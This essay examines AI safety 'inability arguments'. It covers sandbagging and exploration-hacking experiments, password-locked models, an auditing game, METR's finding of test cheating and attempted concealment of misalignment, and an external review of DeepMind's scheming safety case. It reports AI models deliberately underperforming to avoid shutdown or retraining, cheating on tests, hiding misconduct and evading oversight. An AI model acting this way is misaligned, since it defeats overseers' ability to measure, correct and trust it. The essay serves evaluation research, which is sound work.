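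*Rich domain*, a page of notes on the same idea, suggests a reason for being so strict. It mentions a clock circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. The algorithm arranged transistors into a radio and used the radio to make the clock. People who thought of the task as wiring would not have listed radio waves among the things the search could use.

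Still, according to Arbital's *Advanced safety*, methods that would fail for an advanced AI might be useful for an agent that runs a known algorithm and doesn't improve itself. The agent would have to be powerful enough to be useful, and people would have to be able to know that it won't become advanced. Even then, it might find unexpectedly strong strategies in one area, which the page calls "flashes of domain-specific advancement".

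In his later *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also seems to accept that weak systems can solve some problems safely. But he argues that humanity can't retreat to solving only these "safe weak problems" and that failure on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal.

The best reply to the difficulty is that some judgements of inability are much more reliable than others. We would have to be badly mistaken to be wrong in thinking that a thermostat couldn't take over a power station, but a small mistake could lead us to judge wrongly that a strong language model is just below the level of a skilled attacker. The margin of safety is the size of the mistake needed to make the judgement wrong.

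A simple calculation shows how much the distance matters. Suppose that abilities fall on a single scale, that estimates of them are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and that the errors follow a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a system is really above the danger line is then the part of the curve more than

ln(danger line ÷ estimated ability) ÷ ln(3)

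standard deviations above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Estimated distance below the danger line | Chance that the system is really above it |
|---|---|
| 3 times | about 16% |
| 10 times | about 1.8% |
| 100 times | about 0.0014% |

Moving from three times below the line to a hundred times below it cuts the chance of a mistake by a factor of more than 10,000, even though the method of estimating is equally crude in both cases. The invented numbers probably understate the risk at the bottom of the table, because very large errors are more common in practice than a bell curve implies. Still, distrusting all judgements of inability equally would throw away useful information.

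Coarse judgements also often rest on better evidence. An engineer can see from a thermostat's circuit that it has no way to plan. That conclusion doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to make the thermostat perform well, and better supporting software won't change it. Nobody can determine a language model's limits from its weights in this way. Developers can therefore be most confident in exempting a system when it is far below the line and they understand why.

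Exempting an AI from the test still relies on an assumption about what it can't do, however safe that assumption is. *Rich domain* recommends that people flag every point where they assume an AI's options are few enough for them to understand. A developer could do the same for exemptions by writing down what it assumes the system can't do and what would show that assumption to be false. This would be pointless for a thermostat, but for an agent with a browser it might reveal that nobody had checked the assumption.

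Developers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a weak system as advanced, and may then spend years solving a problem it doesn't have. One commenter on Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset said that he was mainly working on failures that would make a method unusable, such as making AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. He preferred to be less cautious about other failures at first and to become stricter once researchers knew which approaches could work. He compared this with the early days of cryptography, when, he thought, people first needed ideas for a practical system of secure communication.

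That order of work is reasonable as long as researchers have time to tighten their standards later. He thought Yudkowsky's side relied on implausible claims about very fast progress. Since abilities may now double every few months, a developer that postpones the stricter standard needs to say what would make it start applying that standard.

### Models with uneven abilities

Drawing the line at human level would be easier if an AI's abilities rose together. They don't, and systems in 2026 show this clearly.

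On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its safety framework. Five days later, in *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, though OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI therefore considers its best systems extremely dangerous in cybersecurity but still dependent on people in research.

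AISI's cybersecurity tests support the same conclusion, since Claude Mythos Preview completed even the longest of them every time. But the internal OpenAI data that Naam cites suggest much slower progress on messy, real research.

An AI's abilities can be uneven even within one kind of work. GPT-5 reliably completed some of METR's tasks and reliably failed others that take people about as long. Whether it was at "human level" on such tasks depends on which ones a tester chose.

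Applying a human-level threshold would require reducing such a profile to a single yes or no. Suppose that skilled people score 100 in every field, and a hypothetical model scores 150 in cybersecurity, 60 in research and 20 in controlling robots. A rule based on its average, about 77, would exempt the model even though it is better than skilled people at attacking computer systems. A rule based on its highest score would cover it, but would also cover the chess engine, which is far better than any human at one harmless task.

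Developers avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of danger. The hypothetical model would be above the threshold for cyberattacks and below it for harm done by robots. Separate thresholds suit an inability argument better than they suit the omnipotence test, because an agent doesn't necessarily have different aims in each field. If the model would harm people whenever it could, it has the same flaw whether it is currently strong at hacking or at biology.

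One strong ability may also help a system acquire others. Arbital gives programming as an example, since an AI that programs well might improve itself. An AI that could break into computers might steal money or copy a more capable model, even if it were bad at biology and robotics. A developer that exempts its model because most of its abilities are weak would need to show that the strong one can't make up for the weak ones.

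Intermediate systems may also have problems of their own. A commenter on Arbital's page on advanced agents complained that Yudkowsky sometimes suggested researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents, and sometimes that the main difficulties come at intermediate levels, when AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter wanted control methods that would work across a wide range of abilities.

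An AI that is brilliant at breaking into systems but poor at judging whether those systems are real could do harm that an AI with better judgement would avoid. Developers who imagine this AI as omniscient ignore its poor judgement along with every other limit. If they use only the omnipotence test, they might pass a design that is dangerous because the AI's abilities are uneven.

### Over what range does a design stay safe?

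In *Robustness to Scale* (February 2018), Garrabrant argues that a proposal for an AI should keep working as the AI's ability changes, or at least fail gracefully. This avoids the need to set a single level of ability above which the test applies. Developers can instead ask over what range of ability a design stays safe, and then where in that range their system is.

These arguments can be compared by the levels of ability at which they hold. An inability argument works only below some level. Garrabrant's AI that predicts what people would approve of is safe only above some level, once its predictions are good enough. A design passes the omnipotence test only if it stays safe however capable the AI becomes.

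There may be a gap between the abilities at which an AI is safe because it is weak and those at which it is safe because its method is reliable. Suppose that, on some invented scale, an AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe while its ability is below 10, and its method of predicting people's approval becomes reliable only above 50. Between 10 and 50, neither argument shows that it is safe. If ability doubled every four months, successive models would need log₂(5), or about 2.3, doublings to cross the gap. That would take a little over nine months. The developer would need outside restrictions for all that time, or would have to avoid building models in the gap. A rule that exempted weak systems and tested strong ones could hide this problem, because the design would look acceptable at both ends.

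Researchers disagree about how much the lower end of the range matters. One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was less interested in the lower end, because developers can test whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. But in Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), the author reports having always found it obvious that a method should keep working as an AI improves, and only later coming to value methods that keep working when the AI is imperfect.

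Another commenter compared less capable AI systems with guard dogs. A dog might bite an intruder in a police uniform, whereas a human guard would notice the uniform and hold back. Owners either train the dog to recognise police officers or keep it on a leash until a person approves what it does. The leash works because the dog is weaker than its owner, so a similar precaution is sensible for the least capable AI systems but poor for the most capable.

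There is also reason to distrust claims that a design is safe at every scale. A commenter who had studied complex systems pointed out that properties which seem independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. If AI designs are like this, a design that its developer believes passes the omnipotence test is probably safe across a wide but limited range of capability, and the developer would still do well to estimate where that range ends.

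Garrabrant's approach still has the difficulty with exemptions, because a developer has to know how capable its system is before it can say that the system is within the safe range. But it makes the judgement more precise, and so easier to check. Other people can test the claim "This design is safe until the model can plan an attack on a company network without help", whereas "This model isn't advanced" is hard to refute because Arbital doesn't define "advanced" exactly. If a model's abilities are uneven, its developer would need to state a limit for each dangerous ability and for combinations of them, since a design might remain safe after a gain in hacking or a gain in persuasion but not after both.

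## Can inability be shown if the system might hide what it can do?

A developer needs to know what its system can't do, either to exempt it from the omnipotence test or to state the range over which its design is safe. Tests are much better at showing what a system can do, because one success proves an ability, while a failure proves inability only if the test brought out the model's best performance.

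Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, explain why inability is hard to establish. They say a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, when testing whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. A tester can prove that the model possesses the ability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but to prove that it doesn't, the tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

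Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has some dangerous ability, and has a test that would reveal the ability nine times out of ten. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

If the model also failed a second, independent test, the probability that it has the ability would fall to about 0.25 per cent. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that a model with the ability would hide it on every test, the probability that this model has it is about 12 per cent after one failure and still about 11 per cent after ten. The extra tests add very little because a model that hid the ability once would hide it again.

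The even chance in this example is a guess about what the model is inclined to do. Developers make inability arguments partly to avoid relying on such guesses. In the story of the diamond, the guards have only ever seen the infant crawl. If it can already walk but crawls whenever an adult is in the room, the diamond is less safe than they think.

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model underperforms on purpose, but abilities can also stay hidden without any plan on the model's part. A tester may use the wrong prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A company might hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer might also hide an ability by accident,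 by trying to remove it with methods that are too shallow.

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. The developer can show that the model can't sandbag, monitor it for signs that it intends to, or prevent it from doing so. Researchers have tested prevention most thoroughly.

### Training the model to do its best

The main way to prevent sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well. A model that has learned to do well on those examples could keep hiding its ability only by doing badly on test questions of the same kind, which Balesni and colleagues expect to be very hard.

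Balesni and colleagues also list what must be true for the method to work. The model must be unable to resist the training, for instance by manipulating how the training changes its weights. Current systems may be far from able to do this. The examples must come from someone at least as good at the task as the model is at its best, and they must suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that could solve physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by running a simulation. If every example shows a derivation but the model is much better at simulations, the training may steer it away from its best method.

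To test fine-tuning on models with known hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the hidden performance without the password.

On tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the models had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning fell clearly short of recovering the full ability, probably because the models couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.

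Weak demonstrators were a bigger problem. Examples from a less capable model raised the locked models above that model's level but often left them far below their own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

They also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any good ones. This often worked, but success depended on how good the locked model's answers were at first. On maths problems, where its visible answers were very poor, the model rarely produced a correct solution for training to reinforce.

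Hiding that comes from fine-tuning may be easier to undo than hiding that arises in other ways. In a small-scale experiment, unlocking models that had learned to hide part of their ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that learned to hide it later. Even so, a small number of examples was enough.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later comparison of several methods by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), those based on fine-tuning were also generally the most effective. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Hofstätter's test models with extra protection withstood prompting but not fine-tuning on programming tasks.

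In these experiments, researchers trained the models to hide an ability, so the results don't show that a model would choose to hide one. They do show that careful prompting can fail to reveal an ability hidden this way, and that a few good examples usually recover it.

### An auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability, but a developer or outside auditor usually doesn't. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, studied that situation in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on some tests unless given a password. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditing team, which had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

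| Model | What it was | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, before training | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hid nothing, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
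| Yew | Hid nothing; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They judged only Oak correctly. They concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy, although it was sandbagging on more tasks than any other.

The testers relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They expected a good prompt to raise a sandbagging model's score much more than an ordinary model's, but unrelated prompts sometimes raised ordinary models' scores just as much. Their expectations also misled them about Yew, a padded copy of a small model they had been given as a trusted comparison. They found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better.

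The auditors also had probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct demonstrations. One demonstration per test was enough to expose Cedar, but the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises, and by then they had become less suspicious of Oak. When the researchers trained Oak on those exercises after the game, one demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

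That was much more than the 13 points Oak gained when given the password, so the training seems to have done more than uncover what Oak was hiding. The training also helped some models that were hiding nothing. Baobab, for example, gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, which the auditors took as a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish removing sandbagging, which the training did every time, from detecting it, which was harder.

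For an inability argument, getting a model to stop hiding its abilities matters more than detecting that it hides them. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use its score after training without working out why the score rose. If training slightly improves a model that wasn't hiding anything, the developer overestimates the danger slightly, which is safer than underestimating it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training in the short term.

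However, the demonstrations have to match the test. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password. Training on other tasks also helped with Cedar, which hid its ability broadly, but it didn't work on Oak, which sandbagged selectively. A developer would therefore need good demonstrations for every dangerous ability it wants to rule out.

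Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones. Their tests also had clear right answers, whereas open-ended tasks make it easier for a model to hide what it can do. They studied ten models, including those from a practice game, and one team of auditors, so they could not estimate how often auditors in general would succeed.

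### Rewarding success when nobody can demonstrate it

Nobody can demonstrate a task that is beyond every available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues expected fine-tuning to become unreliable in such cases, where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of its teachers. The developer may still be able to recognise success and reward it through reinforcement learning.

Clymer and colleagues noted that this kind of training has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Jang and colleagues studied what happens if a model deliberately causes this by avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward, which they call exploration hacking. They trained models with 14 billion weights to underperform in some situations, then tried to bring the ability back.

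In one coding experiment, the original model passed about 65 per cent of the test cases. The altered model also passed about 65 per cent on ordinary tasks, but only about 20 per cent when it saw a sign that it was in a safety test. When the researchers had trained a model only lightly to underperform, reinforcement learning restored its ability. Models trained more thoroughly to underperform stayed weak on the safety tests even after reinforcement learning, and continued to do well elsewhere.

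In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer biology questions with a search tool. Its accuracy rose on ordinary questions but fell on questions that looked like safety tests, even though the researchers rewarded correct answers. Someone who saw only the results on the apparent safety tests could have concluded that the model couldn't learn the material.

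The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on demonstrations. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy on the apparent safety tests from 80 to 98 per cent. On the programming tasks, the lightly trained model recovered after about 80 steps and the thoroughly trained one after 100. The programming demonstrations were good answers selected from a smaller model's work, so the demonstrator didn't have to be stronger overall than the model being trained, as long as someone could identify its good answers.

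Two other methods helped detect the hiding. Another AI model could tell these models from weak ones by reading their answers. Adding a little random noise to the weights raised the programming model's score for a while, but steadily lowered its score on ordinary tasks. Jang and colleagues caution that their models were easy to catch because the models reasoned openly about underperforming.

A developer can also learn more from reinforcement learning by using tests that give partial credit. Models found this training harder to resist than training that marked answers only as right or wrong, because some of their attempts scored better than others. So if a model fails to improve when only complete successes count, that is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

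Other work from 2026 tries to reduce the need for strong demonstrators. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues recovered almost all the hidden performance of two kinds of test model with help only from a weaker model, which first supplied examples and then judged the answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's internal components and doesn't require the password, since a tester who had the password wouldn't need the method. Finke and colleagues also built a test model to resist elicitation. Further training eventually elicited its hidden performance, but this took longer than for most earlier test models.

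These results are encouraging for developers who have good examples and time to use them. But they all come from models that researchers built, and a method that has unlocked every model so far might still fail on one that hides its abilities differently.

### Is the model too weak to hide anything?

A developer could avoid much of this work by showing that its model isn't capable of sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues say that a scheming model must realise that somebody with opposing aims has power over it, then decide to play along, evade that person's oversight or change that person's aims. A model that can't reason in this way can't fail a test as part of a scheme.

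The developer still has to show that the model can't reason in this way. If its evidence is a test that the model fails, the original problem comes back, because a model able to reason strategically might have failed that test on purpose too. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a developer can't argue that a model is too weak to sandbag while testing the very abilities that sandbagging requires. Testing a simpler ability doesn't help if the only evidence is still that the model failed.

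The regress stops once the developer has evidence that doesn't depend on the model's effort. Balesni and colleagues mention that people can tell from GPT-2's architecture and training data that it can't process audio. Few claims about a modern model's reasoning are that simple, but a developer can also compare the model with its predecessors. If abilities have risen steadily with each slightly larger model and the new model scores lower, somebody should investigate. This works only if abilities grow predictably and the developer tests models at close enough intervals. A model that gains the ability to sandbag in one large jump might go undetected.

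Fine-tuning can also end the regress, because people can demonstrate simple abilities well. Few people could write good examples of planning a major cyberattack, but almost anyone could do so for recognising that a question comes from a test. If the model still can't learn this from good examples, it probably can't sandbag strategically.

That conclusion still depends on the model being unable to resist fine-tuning, but the margin of safety is much wider. A model might need only a modest improvement to help with a cyberattack, but to resist fine-tuning it would need an extraordinary ability to steer its own training. The developer is therefore relying on an inability that is likely to last longer.

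This works best for weak models. GPT-2 was far from able to fail selected tests strategically, but the same checks would probably show that leading models in 2026 can. Jang and colleagues divide exploration hacking into five steps: knowing that training is under way, being inclined to think strategically about it, working out a plan, acting on it, and keeping it up throughout training. A developer only needs to show that one of these is missing. The leading models in their study mainly lacked the inclination to act, which is a tendency and gives little evidence about what they can do.

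Even a sound argument of this kind covers only models that sandbag strategically. A password-locked model can underperform without strategizing, because someone has trained it to fail. Balesni and colleagues leave aside the possibility that a developer deliberately trains a model to underperform, so an outside auditor who doesn't trust the developer would still need other evidence.

### Is the model trying?

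If a model can sandbag, the developer can look for evidence that it is making an honest effort. The most direct evidence is the reasoning that many models write down before answering. Balesni and colleagues distinguish models that can scheme only in plain writing from those that can disguise their reasoning or do it without writing anything. Monitoring this reasoning is promising for the first kind, but in 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought that nobody could yet show it to be reliable for the second.

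A model also has to know when to hold back, so it matters whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This awareness is a concern when the model also has a reason to do badly. Awareness alone doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, since it could also lead the model to try harder, as students usually do when they notice that an exam has started.

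In some trials, Jang and colleagues told leading models that showing strong ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the instructions also encouraged strategic thinking and gave the models a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they were told only that they were in training, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid revealing dangerous information.

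When a system gives wrong answers of the last kind, it deliberately underperforms with a good motive. These answers are misleading as evidence of inability, because the developer would mistake the system's restraint for ignorance.

In a second experiment, 12 models had to find out about their training by reading files. Another AI model judged that 23.3 per cent of responses involved exploration hacking when the models had the most information, compared with 17.9 per cent when they had the least. Many other models considered their situation without underperforming. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't explore-hack spontaneously, but 17.9 per cent is a substantial rate, even if the researchers had arranged the files.

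This is the strongest evidence here of intent to hide ability, because the AI judge examined the reasons models gave as well as their scores. It shows that models can deliberately hide ability when their environment gives them a motive. It doesn't show how often they would do so in an ordinary test, and the judge could have misread some of the reasoning.

A measurement can also go wrong when a model cheats to get a better result. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

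The result depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone shifts the estimate by over 18 months of progress, which is longer than most safety margins a developer could hope to claim.

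Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when measuring how well a model works without cheating. But cheating on a task is poor evidence that the model couldn't have done it properly, since it may have cheated because that was easier. Finding a flaw in the test software is also a skill, and in a test of hacking it might be the skill the tester is worried about. A developer making an inability argument would be unwise to rely on the lowest figure.

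None of the three readings suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was hiding its ability. A model that steals the answers acts as though it wants a high score, whereas sandbagging means deliberately scoring low. Still, a model could try for high scores on programming tasks and hold back on tests where a high score would bring restrictions. METR's results mainly show that ability is hard to measure.

METR did have separate evidence of concealment. OpenAI shared reports of incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also observed that the model knew a good deal about its situation and reasoned about the test environment. These findings suggest that the model was willing to hide misconduct, which makes its test results harder to trust, but they don't show that it underperformed.

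METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, from which it inferred that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the developer's data and a comparison with other models because METR's own measurement was inconclusive.

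METR also found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice more serious tendencies too, such as systematically seeking power. It credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use and for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have become better at evading detection. It says that tests before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

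## What did Google DeepMind's published inability case establish?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming in enough detail for outsiders to check each step. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argue that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming when people inside the company used it.

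A year later, six outside reviewers tested the argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that accepts an argument only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They also tried to show that the system was unsafe, because a developer reviewing its own work tends to look for confirmation.

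Before the review started, DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim, and it had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. Barrett and colleagues praised the company for publishing its reasoning and tests, and said the gaps they found were typical of the field.

### Stealth and situational awareness

Phuong and colleagues claim that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, the ability to act against its developer's wishes without anyone noticing. The other is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant facts about its own circumstances and use them. If they are right, a misaligned model that lacks either ability can't cause severe harm.

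DeepMind bases its claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. For its claim about situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus.

The inability case holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. But a model that hid one would probably hide the other too, so both judgements could be wrong at once. Suppose DeepMind is 90 per cent sure that its model lacks each ability. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the model has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. In the worst case, that chance is 10 per cent.

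Barrett and colleagues doubt that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. A stealthy model without situational awareness might learn what it needs from the text its users give it. A situationally aware model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommend that DeepMind show that its model lacks both abilities, a claim that would be much harder to support. With the same invented figures and independent judgements, DeepMind could be 99 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one ability but only 81 per cent sure that it lacks both.

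The reviewers also found little evidence for the two requirements themselves. The works DeepMind cites suggest that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but they don't show that a "basic" level is the right minimum. DeepMind labels its evidence about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

DeepMind listed reasons why the comparison with employees might fail. An AI may act too fast for people to follow, have more opportunities to do harm, or write code that its reviewers can't understand. To save money, a company may also watch its AI less closely than its staff. DeepMind still expected its argument to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk these problems add.

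### Sixteen tests

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has to reach a goal without raising suspicion. In one, it works as a customer-support agent that must follow rules, and an automatic system occasionally checks whether it does. In the awareness tests, the model usually has to notice and deal with something about its own setup that prevents it from finishing a task.

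DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's stealth scores with those of people and set a pass rate for awareness. By these standards, Phuong and colleagues judged that the model lacked the abilities it would need. But they warned that the human scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

DeepMind ran the tests again on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, though the report elsewhere mentions five stealth tests. Overall, it performed much like the 2.5 models, but it did better on some awareness tests and much worse on one stealth test.

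All but one of the models in that comparison had 50 attempts. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That rate may be enough for a model to succeed if it gets thousands of opportunities in use. DeepMind is stricter in its cybersecurity tests, where it counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds even once in 10 to 200 attempts.

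Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers often need to show that a system capable of severe harm fails only about once in a billion times. Showing this by testing alone would take around three billion attempts without a failure. DeepMind's tests wouldn't have to meet that standard by themselves, because a model that passes one stealth test is still far from causing a catastrophe. But DeepMind would then need other kinds of evidence, and its argument rests almost entirely on test results.

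The eleven awareness tests also provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because nine of them are variations of one task, in which the model has to change its own settings to continue. The reviewers count about three distinct tests. If each failed test halved the odds that the model had the ability, eleven independent failures would divide those odds by 2,048, but three would divide them by only eight. A model might also understand its situation well and still fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly.

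The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two others were weak evidence against it. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35 and 56 per cent of the time, although the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

To weigh the results, they asked whether each one would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the behaviour these tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Part of their doubt came from the possibility of sandbagging, which DeepMind acknowledged but took no steps to rule out.

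### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm?

DeepMind's argument combines the two kinds of inability that Balesni and colleagues distinguish, being unable to scheme and being unable to do serious harm. The awareness tests help show whether the model can scheme, since a model that can't work out its situation can't plan around its overseers. The stealth tests help show whether its schemes would succeed.

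However, stealth matters only if somebody is watching, and a model that is unable to do harm would fail even if nobody opposed it. Balesni and colleagues would therefore test the harmful abilities directly, including sabotage, hacking and self-replication. DeepMind, by contrast, assumes that people oversee the model about as well as they oversee employees. Its case thus relies partly on restrictions outside the model, as a control argument does, and the reviewers said they were confused about which kind of argument they were reading.

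| Claim about the model | What developers test | Does it rely on human oversight? | What would end the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't scheme | Awareness and strategic reasoning | No | The model learns to plan around its overseers |
| It can't do serious harm, even unopposed | Sabotage, hacking, self-replication | No | The model gains one of these abilities |
| It can't get past ordinary oversight (DeepMind's claim about stealth) | Stealth, compared with people | Yes | The model gets stealthier, or the oversight gets weaker |

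DeepMind's claim about stealth could therefore become false even if the model doesn't change. If employees start approving AI-written code faster than they can read it, the same model needs less stealth.

Stealth tests also leave a gap in the argument that a model can't scheme. Balesni and colleagues note that somebody could train a model to insert flaws in software even if the model could never have thought of it on its own. To address this, a developer would need evidence that nobody had tampered with the training data, that the model couldn't do serious harm even after such training, or that other safeguards would catch it.

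### What counts as severe harm, and where?

Phuong and colleagues don't define severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the company's wider safety plans, describes it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody can review a claim that severe harm won't happen unless they know what counts as severe. They define it as a single incident that causes losses of more than a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

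The argument's scope is also unclear. DeepMind says that it covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so a model used across the company could affect billions of people. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming.

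The reviewers wanted a description of the whole system the argument covers, and wrote their own with eleven parts, including memory, tools, access controls and the people who approve the model's work. They say DeepMind's tests examine only one part, the language model. This is slightly overstated for the later tests, because DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro supporting software that helped it reason and plan. But most of the awareness tests take place in a single session, so they miss anything a model might learn about its situation over weeks of work.

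How much these omissions matter depends on what DeepMind used the argument for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it supported the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was a research exercise, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was research, it's less surprising that DeepMind left out much of the documentation that safety engineers expect. But DeepMind cites the argument in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, which describes the model to the public, so readers could reasonably take it as a reason to think the model safe.

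### Great harm without stealth

According to DeepMind's diagram, people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, even though nobody was hiding anything.

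These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital lost less than half of the billion dollars the reviewers require for severe harm. Both examples were also accidents, whereas DeepMind is concerned with a model that causes harm on purpose. Shah and colleagues class accidents separately, as "mistakes". They leave these out of their plan because they think ordinary safety practices make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely.

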